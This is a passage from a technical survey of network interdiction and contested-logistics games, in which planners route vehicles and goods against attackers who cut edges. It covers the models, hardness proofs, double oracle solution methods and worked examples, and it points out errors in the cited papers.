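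Kosmas and colleagues also describe a model by Soleimani-Alyar and Ghaffari-Hadigheh (2017) with several periods, in which goods cross the network instantly. They cite Malaviya and colleagues (2012) and Jabarzare and colleagues (2020) for applications to drug trafficking. In all these models, the planner can respond to an attack only by re-routing flow. If the planner can also add edges from one period to the next, methods based on repeated flows no longer apply, because the same paths are not available in every period.

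Kosmas and colleagues allow such additions in a model of domestic sex trafficking. The flow represents traffickers' control over their victims. The attacks include arrests, and services such as housing and health care that help victims leave. Traffickers may respond by recruiting new victims or replacing people who have been arrested. Both sides choose their plans before the first period and carry them out over the whole horizon. The solution method, column-and-constraint generation, finds the best attack against a list of the traffickers' responses, adds their best response to that attack to the list, and repeats. In tests on synthetic networks, preventing recruitment could matter as much as removing people already in the network.

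*A Dynamic Network Interdiction Problem* (Lunday and Sherali, 2010) lets both sides revise their strategies during the game. Each has a reaction time, the time it takes to observe the network, decide and act. If the attacker can react every four days and the planner every six, the model uses two-day steps, and both change their strategies at the same time every twelve days. In between, the planner may still route goods using outdated information about the network, and incurs a penalty for any goods above an edge's reduced capacity.

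The attacker has a budget for each period and one for the whole horizon, and incurs costs for changing strategy as well as for attacking. The objective combines these costs and the planner's penalties with the flow, so the optimum isn't necessarily the smallest possible delivery. Lunday and Sherali rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer nonlinear program and propose a heuristic for larger cases. They assume that both sides consider only the current state of the network, so the attacker can't save resources for a later, more damaging attack.

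*Dynamic shortest-path interdiction* by Sefair and Smith (2016) studies an attacker who plans ahead. Each time a traveller reaches a node, the attacker may lengthen some edges, up to a fixed total for the whole trip, and the traveller may then change route. The exact method works through every situation the two could reach. It takes exponential time in general but polynomial time on networks without directed cycles.

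## Supply plans with vehicles, warehouses and demands

In the flow models, goods move without vehicles, and only an edge's capacity limits how much can cross it. A real supply plan must also specify which truck, train or plane carries each load and where vehicles hand goods over to one another, and it must account for whether the goods that arrive are useful together. *Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) models all of this in a single zero-sum game.

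The planner has several vehicles. Each has a starting place, limits on weight and volume, and its own set of edges and travel times, so a train stays on the railway and a plane crosses a region faster than a truck. The goods come in several types of package. Some nodes have warehouses, where vehicles can load and unload, and a warehouse may start with a supply of some packages or have a demand for others. All deliveries must arrive within T time steps. The attacker removes edges up to a budget B, and a removed edge stays closed for all T steps.

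### Following one delivery

Suppose a depot holds 6 tents and 6 stoves for a town where six families each need one tent and one stove. The deadline is four hours away, and the planner has three vehicles:

- A train can carry 8 packages from the depot to a junction in one hour.
- A van starts at the junction and can carry 4 packages to the town in one hour. The drive back takes another hour.
- A truck can carry 4 packages from the depot straight to the town in two hours.

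The train leaves at hour 0 and reaches the junction at hour 1 with 4 tents and 4 stoves. The van waits there for the train, takes half the load to the town, then returns for the rest and delivers it at hour 4. Meanwhile the truck delivers the other 2 tents and 2 stoves, so all six families get what they need. Each vehicle's route is a path through its own time-expanded network. For example, the van's path visits the junction at hours 0 and 1, the town at hour 2, the junction at hour 3 and the town at hour 4.

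The attacker can now remove any one link. A vehicle that reaches the removed link is lost with everything on board, but the goods it unloaded earlier still count.

| Link removed | Vehicle lost | Packages that arrive | Families supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 | 6 |
| Road from depot to town | Truck | 8 | 4 |
| Road from town back to junction | Van, after one delivery | 8 | 4 |
| Railway from depot to junction | Train | 4 | 2 |
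| Road from junction to town | Van, before any delivery | 4 | 2 |

### Routes before the attack, loads after it

The planner chooses the routes without knowing the attack, then sees the attack and chooses the loads. If the attack removes the railway, the planner can put 2 tents and 2 stoves on the truck and supply two families. A planner who had already filled the truck with 4 tents, leaving all the stoves for the train, would supply no families.

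Loading late also helps when goods are scarce. If the depot held only 2 tents and 2 stoves, the planner could still supply two families after any single removal, because either the truck or the train and van would get through. If the planner had to divide the goods between the truck and the train beforehand, an attacker who knew the division could always limit the planner to supplying one family.

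Černý and colleagues credit the two stages to Bertsimas and colleagues, whose edge-based planner reserves space on edges and routes goods within it after the attack. Here, the planner reserves space by choosing the vehicles' routes. Černý and colleagues argue that dispatchers can change a load more easily than a route, and that the game is easier to solve if each side still makes only one move. The assumption is a little artificial, because the planner knows which edges are gone when loading the vehicles but still sends some vehicles to those edges. The value of the game is at least what a planner could expect with fixed loads, and at most what a planner could expect if the routes could change too.

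Since vehicles cannot be split as flows can, the planner may have to choose among several plans at random and keep the draw secret.

### Goods that are useful only together

A tent without a stove adds nothing to the payoff. Economists call this Leontief utility, after Wassily Leontief, who studied production from inputs in fixed proportions. For a warehouse w with a demand, let D(w, p) be the amount of package type p that one unit of demand requires, s(w, p) the amount in stock at the end, U(w) the largest number of units that count and g(w) the payoff per unit. The planner's payoff is the sum over these warehouses of

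g(w) × min(U(w), the smallest ratio s(w, p)/D(w, p) among the package types that w needs).

In the example, the town needs one tent and one stove per family, U is 6 and g is 1. If 4 tents and 1 stove arrive, the payoff is min(6, 4, 1) = 1. The formula printed in the paper has a maximum instead of the outer minimum, which would give a payoff of 6 even if nothing arrived, but the paper's integer programs correctly treat U(w) as an upper limit.

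Packages are divisible in this model, so finding the best loads for given routes and a given attack is a linear program. Both sides have finitely many choices, so by the minimax theorem the game has a value, which is the largest average payoff the planner can guarantee against every attack. The paper's formula for this value has "max" and "min" swapped, which would mean the planner tries to deliver as little as possible.

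The game has too many plans to be solved as a table. If four vehicles each have four choices at each of ten steps, there are 4⁴⁰ plans, or about 10²⁴.

### Why the planner's problem is hard

Černý and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT to it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether each variable in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that all the formula's clauses hold. Each clause joins at most three terms with "or", as in "x or not y".

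In the corresponding supply network, each variable is a fork with a "true" branch and a "false" branch. One large vehicle drives through all the forks in order, taking one branch at each, and reaches the destination just as time runs out. Each clause is a small vehicle with one package, which it can leave at a warehouse on any branch that makes the clause true. The large vehicle collects the packages on its route, so it can deliver all of them exactly when some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause.

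With the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "x or not y", the large vehicle can deliver all three packages by taking both "true" branches. The first and third packages can wait on x's branch and the second on y's. If the clause "not x or not y" is added, no route can collect more than three of the four packages. The destination demands all four for a payoff of 1, so the value of the game falls to 3/4.

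The attacker has no influence on this network, because the only edge within its budget is a loop at the destination. The proof therefore also shows that computing the planner's best response is NP-hard. The value of the game is the largest share of clauses that can be satisfied at once. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that this share is hard to approximate, so no polynomial-time algorithm for the supply game has an approximation ratio below 8/7 unless P = NP.

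The difficulty comes from vehicles that cannot split up and that depend on one another for handovers. If half of the large vehicle could take each branch, finding the best plan would be a linear program. Matched proportions do not cause the difficulty, because the proof needs only one package type and one demand.

### Why the attacker's problem is hard

The proof for the attacker's best response starts from the set cover problem, which asks whether b sets from a given collection together contain every element. The planner now has one vehicle with one package. Each set becomes an edge that takes one unit of the budget to remove, and each element becomes a route that crosses the edges of all the sets containing it. The planner picks one of these routes uniformly at random. An attacker with a budget of b can stop every delivery exactly when b sets cover all the elements.

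With the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, each of the three routes crosses two edges. Removing one edge stops two routes, so the package still arrives a third of the time. Removing two edges stops all three. (The paper gives the vehicle 2n + 1 steps, where n is the number of elements. A route through all m sets takes 2m + 1 steps, so the time horizon should depend on m instead.)

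This problem is hard because routes can overlap and the budget can grow. If the budget covers only two edges, the attacker can try every pair. Despite both hardness results, Černý and colleagues solved the game on two maps with a double oracle, which adds one best response at a time.

### Hedging on two maps

The first map shows southern Britain, divided into provinces from the Second World War video game *Hearts of Iron IV*. The planner has two trains that carry 20 packages each and two trucks that carry 5 each. Two depots each hold 20 pairs of boots, 20 rifles and 20 helmets. A soldier needs one of each, so a full train can equip 6⅔ soldiers (the model allows fractions). Without an attacker, the planner can equip 31.7 soldiers in ten time steps. If the attacker can remove two edges, the value of the game is 9.26.

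At the equilibrium, the planner mixes four plans. The first train starts at a depot near the places with demand and can leave in two directions. It goes only left with probability 4/9, only right with probability 4/9, and right then left with probability 1/9. When it goes right, it unloads partway and leaves the last stretch to the trucks. Using both directions exposes the train to attacks on either side, but the first load still arrives if the attacker has cut the left side. In one plan, a truck makes a detour to avoid sharing an edge with the train.

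The second train makes the same long trip to the far depot in all four plans, so the attacker could stop it every time. Yet with probability 7/18, the attacker ignores it and spends both removals on the first train and the trucks. The second train needs most of the available time to bring one load, while the first can deliver more in the same time. Being predictable costs the planner little on a route when the attacker has better targets elsewhere. (The paper names the two edges in this attack inconsistently. One version closes both of the first train's ways out of its depot, which fits the explanation better.)

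The second map has 17 nodes and covers the region around Mariupol, Donetsk and Rostov-on-Don, with roads, railways and airfields from OpenStreetMap. One train, one truck and one plane have five hours to serve two places. Fully meeting the first demand is worth 1.3, and the second 1.1.

Without an attacker, the best plan scores 1.60. The plane brings goods to the train, which takes them to one of the two places, and the truck gathers goods, which the plane flies to the other place. Both deliveries depend on handovers between vehicles, so an attacker who knows the plan can reduce the score to zero by removing two edges. With optimal randomized play, the average score is 1.04, or 65% of the score without an attacker.

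In the equilibrium plans, the truck usually drives to one of the two places itself. It follows its original route only in the least likely of the five plans the paper shows. The probabilities of these five plans add up to 0.91, so the planner must use at least one other plan. The attacker always targets the train, which has the fewest alternative routes.

### Why spreading the routes is not enough

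Černý and colleagues tested whether a planner could get similar protection just by using many different routes. Their least-overlap rule finds a chosen number of plans, each of which reaches a minimum score when there is no attacker, and keeps use of the busiest edge as low as possible, counting every vehicle in every plan. The planner then picks one of these plans at random with equal probability, and the attacker, who knows the probabilities, responds with the best attack.

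| | Southern Britain | 17-node region |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 31.7 | 1.60 |
| Value of the game, two removals | 9.26 | 1.04 |
| Least-overlap rule, best setting | 4.29 | 0.73 |
| Least-overlap rule, worst setting | 1.11 | 0.34 |

Even with its best settings, the rule achieves only 46% of the game's value on the first map and 70% on the second. Using more plans doesn't reliably help. On the British map with a minimum score of 20, the planner is left with 3.89 when using three plans, 2.50 with six and 4.29 with seven.

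The one-truck game from the first section shows one likely reason. Under the least-overlap rule, the truck would take each road half the time. The attacker would then always block the better road, and 1.5 tons would arrive on average instead of 2. The rule counts the vehicles that use an edge without considering how much of the delivery depends on it, which is what matters to the attacker.

The rule can also miss the danger in handovers. In the delivery to the six families, the train and the van never share an edge, so neither adds to the other's overlap. But nothing gets through the junction if the attacker removes either the railway or the van's road to the town.

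### What the model leaves out

Neither side can change its plan once the vehicles are moving. A driver who hears that a bridge is gone cannot turn back, and the attacker cannot save a removal for later. Černý and colleagues leave sequential play to future work because it would greatly increase the number of strategies. The planner also has to know the attacker's budget, and the supply plan can do much worse if the planner underestimates it.

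The payoff includes only goods that arrive. When a train is lost, the planner loses the deliveries it would still have made, but there is no penalty for losing the train or its crew. The planner therefore has little to lose by sending a vehicle on a route that the attacker is likely to cut. A planner who valued the vehicles might keep some of them at home.

Both maps use invented supplies and demands, and the train on the second map travels at 200 km/h. The results therefore show how optimal plans behave in the model, but are not estimates of what either region's transport network could deliver under attack.

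### Later models of adversarial logistics

Quantitative models of this kind are still rare. Another paper with the main title *Contested logistics* (2025) describes progress on them as limited and instead uses network science to assess the resilience of strategic highways and railways.

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) simplifies the game to a single vehicle that must travel from one place to another. Crossing edge e adds T(e), a time or distance, to the vehicle's total, plus a penalty P(e) if the attacker has hit the edge. The vehicle continues after a hit, so penalties can accumulate. The planner's best response is therefore a shortest path, where the length of each edge e is T(e) plus P(e) times the probability that the attacker hits it.

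The attacker's best response is a knapsack problem. Each edge has a weight, its removal cost, and a value, which is P(e) times the probability that the vehicle uses it. (The printed value also includes T(e), which the planner incurs whether or not there is an attack.) The game is NP-hard, even on a network with only one route, because the knapsack problem is. If all edges cost the same to attack, however, the attacker picks the k most valuable ones, and the game is a small linear program like the one for delays in the previous section.

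This simpler model works on road maps with up to 56,410 nodes. To measure how often a vehicle would get through, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer assume that a hit destroys the vehicle 50% of the time on a bridge and 20% of the time elsewhere. On the largest map, with an attack budget of 6, a vehicle that always takes the fastest route gets through 1.6% of the time, compared with 29% under the randomized plan. The randomized plan minimizes the average total penalty, so a different plan might get more vehicles through.

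The 2024 model is hard to scale when it must cover both large convoys and detailed route choices. For larger supply operations, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer also suggest first computing an overall delivery plan with a rough model of the attacker, then solving a separate route game for each vehicle. This could lose some of the coordination seen on the British map, where the truck's detour made sense only because of the train's route.

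Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, apply a related idea to disaster relief, using Typhoon Noru, which struck the Philippines in 2022, as their example. The planner first finds the cheapest routes for the trucks. A model of an adversary then raises the cost of the most heavily used links, and the planner solves the problem again. After three rounds, the traffic had spread out:

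| Truck trips | Cheapest plan | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest link | 31 | 22 |
| Three busiest links together | 88 | 59 |
| Central corridor | 109 | 38 |

The new plan delivers less at first, but both plans complete about 90% of deliveries within 350 to 400 minutes.

Spreading traffic helps here for the same reason that the capped flow is optimal against one removal. If closing a link stops every trip that uses it, the busiest link determines the largest possible loss, and spreading traffic reduces that loss from 31 trips to 22. For three closures, the totals of 88 and 59 are upper limits, because they may count the same truck more than once. In the cheapest plan, for example, the two busiest links are consecutive stretches of the same highway. The method also produces one fixed plan instead of a set of plans with optimal probabilities, so an attacker who learns the plan knows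 which link to hit.

Some deliveries must also arrive in the right order, as when a building site needs concrete before timber. Donnel, Lunday and Boardman (2026), in *A Stackelberg framework for disrupting coordinated, multi-asset routing and sequential servicing*, study an attacker who slows down some edges to delay such a sequence as much as possible. The planner sees the delays and then routes several types of vehicle to minimize the total service time, so the attack is fixed and not randomized. Donnel and colleagues tested three heuristics for finding good attacks. The best was an enhanced form of simulated annealing, which starts from one attack, makes small changes and sometimes accepts a worse attack to avoid getting stuck.

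## Solving large games by adding one best response at a time

A planner with four vehicles can have 10²⁴ possible plans, yet the best strategy on the map of southern Britain mixes only four of them. The double oracle algorithm searches for a small set like this without listing every plan. It solves a small version of the game, adds each player's best response and repeats. H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the algorithm in 2003 for planning problems in which an opponent controls the costs. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) adapted it to road networks. The motivating case was Mumbai, where the police began to schedule a limited number of checkpoints after the 2008 attacks.

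### One round of the algorithm

An oracle is a subroutine that returns a player's best response, and double oracle needs one for each player. In the route games below, the payoff is a cost, which the planner wants to keep low and the attacker wants to raise. Each player starts with a list of one or more pure strategies. A round then has four steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists. This is a small table, so a linear program like the one for the truck game gives both players' probabilities.
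2. Find the planner's best response to the attacker's probabilities among all possible plans. Its expected cost is a lower bound on the value of the full game, because the attacker can guarantee at least that cost by using these probabilities.
3. Find the attacker's best response to the planner's probabilities among all possible attacks. Its expected cost is an upper bound, because no attack can cost the planner more.
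4. Stop if the gap between the two bounds is at most a chosen tolerance ε. Otherwise, add the two best responses to the lists and start again.

If the gap is zero, the players' strategies are optimal for the full game. If it is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, because the expected cost under their current strategies lies between the two bounds. *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* (Dziwoki and Horčík, 2025) uses this stopping rule. *Contested Logistics* and *Contested Route Planning* both give a guarantee of 2ε, which is correct but weaker than necessary.

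When the payoff is a delivery, which the planner maximizes, the bounds trade places. The planner's best response then gives the upper bound and the attacker's the lower one. (The formula for the gap in *Contested Logistics* subtracts them in the wrong order. The result is never positive, so the algorithm would stop after its first round.)

### A complete run on three routes

Suppose a vehicle can take one of three routes, with travel costs of 1, 2 and 4. The attacker can attack one route, adding a penalty of 6 if the vehicle takes it. When the algorithm starts, the planner's list contains only route 1, and the attacker's list contains only an attack on route 1.

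| Round | Routes listed | Attacks listed | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Route 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | Attack 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Route 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 | Attack 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 13/3 | 13/3 | 13/3 | 0 | Nothing |

In round 1, the planner has only route 1, at a cost of 1 + 6 = 7. The best response to an attack on route 1 is route 2, which costs 2. Once route 2 is on the list, the planner always takes it, and the attacker's best response raises the cost to 8.

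In round 3, the planner chooses routes 1 and 2 with equal probability and pays 4.5 on average, whichever of the two routes the attacker attacks. The attacker attacks route 1 with probability 7/12. Route 3 would cost the planner only 4, because no attack on the list touches it. The planner therefore always takes route 3 in round 4, and an attack on that route raises the cost to 10.

By round 5, all the strategies are on the lists. The planner now uses each route with probability 1/3, even though the routes have different travel costs, because the attacker would otherwise concentrate on the route with the highest probability. The attacker targets the three routes with probabilities 5/9, 7/18 and 1/18, which gives each route an expected cost of 13/3.

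The gap fell to 0.5 in round 3 and then rose to 6, so it isn't a reliable sign of progress. However, the bounds from earlier rounds stay valid, and those from round 3 already place the value between 4 and 4.5. A solver with a time limit should therefore keep the strategies that gave the best bounds. The latest plan after round 4 always takes route 3 and could cost 10, while the coin toss from round 3 costs at most 4.5 on average.

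This game is so small that the algorithm had to list every strategy. If the game also had a thousand routes with a travel cost of 5, the run would be the same. The expected cost of the planner's best response is at most the game's value, 13/3, so a route that costs 5 even without an attack can never be a best response. The attacker would also ignore those routes, because the planner would never use them.

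### Shortest paths and knapsacks on road maps

In *Contested Route Planning*, where each hit adds a penalty to the vehicle's travel cost, finding the planner's best response is a shortest-path problem and finding the attacker's is a knapsack problem. Both problems are well studied, so each oracle can use an existing fast method.

Černý, Iyengar and Kroer compute the planner's best response with A*, a shortest-path algorithm that searches first in the direction of the destination. A* needs an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high, such as the straight-line distance. Attacks can only make edges longer, so the estimate remains valid in every round.

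Dynamic programming finds the attacker's best response by going through the edges one by one and recording the best result for each amount of budget. Suppose the planner crosses bridge A with probability 0.5, bridge B with probability 0.3 and an ordinary road for certain. The penalties are 3 on a bridge and 1 on the road, so the expected penalties are 1.5, 0.9 and 1. If the attacks cost 3, 2 and 2 and the budget is 4, the best choice is bridge B and the road, for a total of 1.9. Bridge A has the highest expected penalty, but attacking it leaves too little budget for a second attack.

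The attacker can ignore any edge that no current route uses, because that edge has zero value. If an edge's value also included travel costs, as in the paper's printed formula, a long stretch of ordinary road could look like a better target than a short bridge.

Černý, Iyengar and Kroer tested the method on three trips, using maps from OpenStreetMap. The penalty was 3 on bridges and 1 elsewhere. Edges near either end of the trip cost more to attack, and the nearest edges cost more than the whole budget, so the attacker could not block the only way out. The tolerance was 0.1.

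| Trip | Nodes | Edges | Budget of 1 | Budget of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Ukraine | 5,730 | 18,110 | 19 rounds, 1.2 seconds | 49 rounds, 2.7 seconds |
| Southern California, short | 10,440 | 28,316 | 37 rounds, 2.4 seconds | 99 rounds, 8.8 seconds |
| Southern California, long | 56,410 | 158,676 | 53 rounds, 20.1 seconds | 140 rounds, 84.1 seconds |

A larger budget usually takes more rounds, but on the longest trip, a budget of 2 took 127 rounds and 71.5 seconds, while a budget of 3 took 59 rounds and 24.5 seconds. Even after 140 rounds, the restricted game has only about 140 routes and 140 attacks.

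### What randomizing adds to a good route

Černý, Iyengar and Kroer compared the randomized plans with two fixed routes. One was the fastest route, and the other took account of the attacker by trying to limit attacks on bridges. The attacker knows which fixed route the vehicle takes. With the assumption from the previous section that a hit destroys the vehicle half the time on a bridge and a fifth of the time elsewhere, the chances of getting through with a budget of 6 were:

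| Trip | Fastest route | Fixed route that allows for attacks | Randomized plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Ukraine | 8% | 20% | 71% |
| Southern California, short | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Southern California, long | 1.6% | 1.6% | 29% |

On the short Californian trip, the fastest route has 54 edges, including 15 bridges. The attacker can hit five of these bridges, so the vehicle survives with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The best alternative route still includes three attacked bridges and one attacked road, and gives the vehicle a 10% chance of survival. Most of the improvement therefore comes from being unpredictable rather than from finding a better route.

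The long trip has bottlenecks that are hard to avoid. Even with the randomized plan, the vehicle meets two attacked bridges 83% of the time. On the Ukrainian map, which has a denser road network, the vehicle avoids every attack about half the time.

The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking. For the short trip, another table in the same paper gives a 14% chance of meeting no attack and an 86% chance of meeting one attacked bridge, which implies that the vehicle gets through 57% of the time, not 70%. The attacker in the randomized case also tries to maximize penalties, so an attacker who tried to destroy as many vehicles as possible might do more damage. But the gap between 3% and 57% is large enough that the ranking holds after both corrections.

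### Integer programs for loaded vehicles

The oracles are much slower in *Contested Logistics*, where several vehicles pass goods to each other. The planner's best response is an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each vehicle, edge and departure time. It also needs a full set of load variables for each attack the attacker currently uses, because the planner chooses the loads after seeing the attack. Further constraints set a vehicle's load to zero from the moment it is lost.

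On a grid with 80 one-way links, for example, two trucks and ten time steps give about 1,600 yes-or-no variables. With two types of package, each attack in the attacker's mix adds about 3,200 load variables, so the program tends to grow as the mix includes more attacks.

The attacker's problem has a yes-or-no variable for each edge and a set of loads for each plan in the planner's mix. The attacker minimizes the payoff while the planner chooses the loads to maximize it. Černý and colleagues turn this into a single minimization as in Wood's program for fixed attacks, by penalizing goods that continue past a removed edge and then taking the dual of the loading problem.

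To measure how the method scales, Černý and colleagues generated 20 random problems for each setting on grids of 5 by 5, 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 nodes. Two trucks started from opposite corners and supplied the other two corners. The planner had two types of package, and each edge was missing with probability 0.1. Games with an attack budget of one edge were clearly the easiest to solve, while budgets of two and three were about equally hard. A budget of four made the game trivial because the attacker could cut both edges into each destination. When the edges had random attack costs between 1 and 5, the difference in difficulty between a budget of 1 and larger budgets was even greater.

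The largest of these grids has 49 nodes, while the largest road map has 56,410. Both systems use double oracle with similar tolerances relative to their payoffs, and the difference in size comes mainly from how long the best responses take to compute. Finding a shortest path takes a fraction of a second on a large map, but an integer-programming solver can take a long time to coordinate several vehicles even on a small one.

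### Best responses that are only nearly best

Computing the planner's best response takes much of the running time in *Contested Logistics*, so Černý and colleagues stop the solver after five seconds and use the best plan it has found. This is sensible in the early rounds because any plan that improves on the current mix is worth adding. They let the solver run to completion occasionally, and always before the algorithm finishes.

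The final check matters because an imperfect oracle makes the gap look too small. Suppose each response may fall short of the true best response by up to ε₁, and the algorithm stops when neither response improves on the restricted game's solution by more than ε₂. A player's true best response can then improve on that solution by at most ε₁ + ε₂. *Supplementary Materials For XDO* gives a short proof of this for a variant of double oracle. If ε₁ has no known limit, a gap of zero may only mean that the oracle has missed a better plan.

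Neural networks make this problem worse. In very large games, researchers train a neural network by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play, and use it in place of an exact best response. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) mentions successes with this approach in StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a version of the board game Stratego. But training does not show how far the network's response is from the best one, so the bounds on the game's value are no longer certain.

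A trained neural network would add little on road maps, where an exact shortest path is already quick to find. It might be more useful for loaded vehicles, where it could suggest plans in the early rounds, as the five-second solver does, and the integer program could still check the final answer.

### How many rounds the algorithm can need

Double oracle always finishes if both players have finitely many pure strategies. If both best responses are already on the lists, the restricted solution is optimal in the full game and the gap is zero. Otherwise, at least one list grows. There are infinitely many flows, but in the path-based model delivery is linear in the flow, so the oracle can always return one of the finitely many corner solutions of a linear program.

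By this argument, the algorithm takes at most as many rounds as there are strategies, and Zhang and Sandholm show that it can need that many. In one of their games, two players each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only optimal strategy is to name n − 1. But if both players start at 0, the best response is 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to n − 1.

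If the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, a game with 20 digits can be described with only a few dozen states, even though there are about a million numbers to choose from. Double oracle needs a number of rounds proportional to how many numbers there are. Starting from random numbers helps little, because on average the algorithm still has to go through a fixed fraction of all the numbers.

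In another example, a guessing game, one player names a string of digits and the other tries to match it. Every exact optimal strategy uses all the strings, so no algorithm can find one using only a short list of them. An approximate answer is much easier to find, since after 2t rounds neither player can gain more than about 1/t by changing strategy. In the number game, by contrast, even a rough approximation takes exponentially many rounds.

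Neither example is an interdiction game, and double oracle is usually much faster in practice. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough to reach strong strategies even in games with too many states to list. Double oracle took 19 to 140 rounds on the road maps, which is consistent with their report.

In a game with n pure strategies per player, both players have nearly optimal strategies that mix only a few of them. For any fixed accuracy, the number needed is at most proportional to the logarithm of n, so squaring n only doubles this limit. But finding the right pure strategies can take many rounds. Dziwoki and Horčík cite a 2016 result by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren that any method based only on best responses needs, in the worst case, about √n rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. For n = 10²⁴, √n is a trillion, and dividing by the logarithmic factors, which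 come to a few hundred thousand, leaves a number of rounds in the millions.

Dziwoki and Horčík avoid this limit with an oracle that adds random noise to the payoffs before it picks a best response. In a number game where every win scores 1, any higher number is a best response, so without noise the oracle's choice can move up by only one each round. With noise, the oracle picks a higher number at random, which halves the remaining distance on average. They prove that double oracle then needs at most 1 + 4 ln n rounds on average for n numbers, or about 56 for a million. The number of rounds is also logarithmic when a win by one scores 2.

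On a network, Dziwoki and Horčík add noise to the edge costs and then run an ordinary shortest-path search, because adding noise to each path would require listing every path, which the algorithm is meant to avoid. In tests on grids where the attacker multiplies the cost of one edge by ten, the noise reduced the number of rounds. In games with random payoffs, it didn't help, and too much of it made the algorithm slower. It is still unknown whether noise guarantees a logarithmic number of rounds in every game.

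### Adding single paths instead of whole flows

Double oracle works less well when the planner splits goods among many routes, because each pure strategy is then a complete flow, which may use many paths. *Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) adds paths one at a time and uses a linear program to calculate how much to send along each.

The network with six roads and three bridges has 18 paths, but it has 3⁶ = 729 complete flows even if we count only those in which each road carries 1 ton and sends it over a single bridge. A linear program can represent any of these flows, and any mixture of them, using the 18 paths.

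In Guo and colleagues' game, smugglers send goods through a network with capacities, and the border patrol opens k of its possible checkpoints at random. The smugglers play the part of the planner. A checkpoint catches a fixed share of the goods that pass it, so a path with two open checkpoints that each catch half lets a quarter through. The algorithm starts with a few checkpoint plans and paths and repeats three steps:

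1. Solve the linear program for the current lists, which gives the patrol's probabilities, the smugglers' flow and a value u(e) for extra capacity on each edge.
2. Find the set of checkpoints that catches the most of the current flow, and add it to the patrol's list.
3. Find the path for which the average share of goods that gets through exceeds the sum of u(e) along the path by the most. If the difference is positive, add the path to the smugglers' list.

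The algorithm stops when step 2 returns a plan that is already on the list and step 3 finds no path with a positive difference. Each new checkpoint plan adds a variable, or column, to the linear program, and each new path adds a constraint, so Guo and colleagues call the method column and constraint generation.

Choosing the best checkpoints is NP-hard in general, but a greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible catch. It opens the checkpoint that catches the most, then repeatedly adds the one that catches the most of what is left. Guo and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the final randomized strategy if the algorithm uses this rule throughout.

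The greedy rule had no such guarantee for fixed attacks, because the planner could re-route after each removal. Here the flow is already committed when the patrol chooses. If 8 tons pass two checkpoints that each catch half, the first catches 4 tons and the second only 2 more, so the greedy rule never misses a large gain that appears only when checkpoints are combined.

Finding the best new path is harder with checkpoints than in *Contested Route Planning*, where each hit adds its own penalty and the planner can sum the penalties edge by edge. The shares of flow that get through each checkpoint multiply along a path, so the value of an edge depends on the rest of the path. Guo and colleagues use a local search that replaces parts of a path with detours, and they run an exact nonlinear integer program only when the search finds no improvement.

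They compared the methods on random networks that resemble road maps, with an average of 2.7 to 3 links per node:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete linear program | Ran out of its 8 GB of memory before reaching 30 nodes |
| Double oracle with whole flows | Exceeded 30 minutes at 50 nodes, or at 40 on the densest networks |
| Column and constraint generation with fast heuristics | Solved networks with 60 nodes, over 40 possible checkpoints and 20 patrol teams |

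A 60-node network is small compared with the road maps above, but the number of checkpoints is realistic. In 2009, the US Border Patrol had 39 tactical checkpoints near the Mexican border and could staff only a few at a time.

### Building one robust flow from a list of attacks

When the planner must commit to a single flow that the attacker can see, only the list of attacks has to grow. In *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*, Ghosh and Jaillet (2019) find the flow that does best against every attack on the list, then add the attack that does the most damage to that flow. The Benders method for fixed attacks reverses these roles and keeps a growing list of flows.

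The six roads and three bridges show how it works if the attacker can remove two edges and the planner can re-route only within the reserved amounts:

| Round | Pairs of bridges on the list | Planner's flow | Delivery against the list | Delivery after the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6 tons over bridge 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 6 tons over bridge 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 2, 1 and 3 | 3 tons each over bridges 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
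| 4 | All three pairs | 2 tons over each bridge | 2 | 2 |

The delivery against the list is an upper bound on what the planner can guarantee, and it never rises as the list grows. The delivery after the worst attack is a lower bound. The two bounds meet at 2 tons, the value of the game, after the algorithm has listed only three of the 36 possible attacks.

Ghosh and Jaillet's own model is harder because the planner can re-route goods through spare capacity next to a failed edge and also pays for transport. They prove that the planner's problem is NP-hard and use two heuristics for the attacker on large city networks. The first chooses one edge at a time. The second repeatedly divides the network at random into smaller parts and solves the problem for each part. It then searches for the best attack among the edges found. The algorithm keeps the better of the two attacks.

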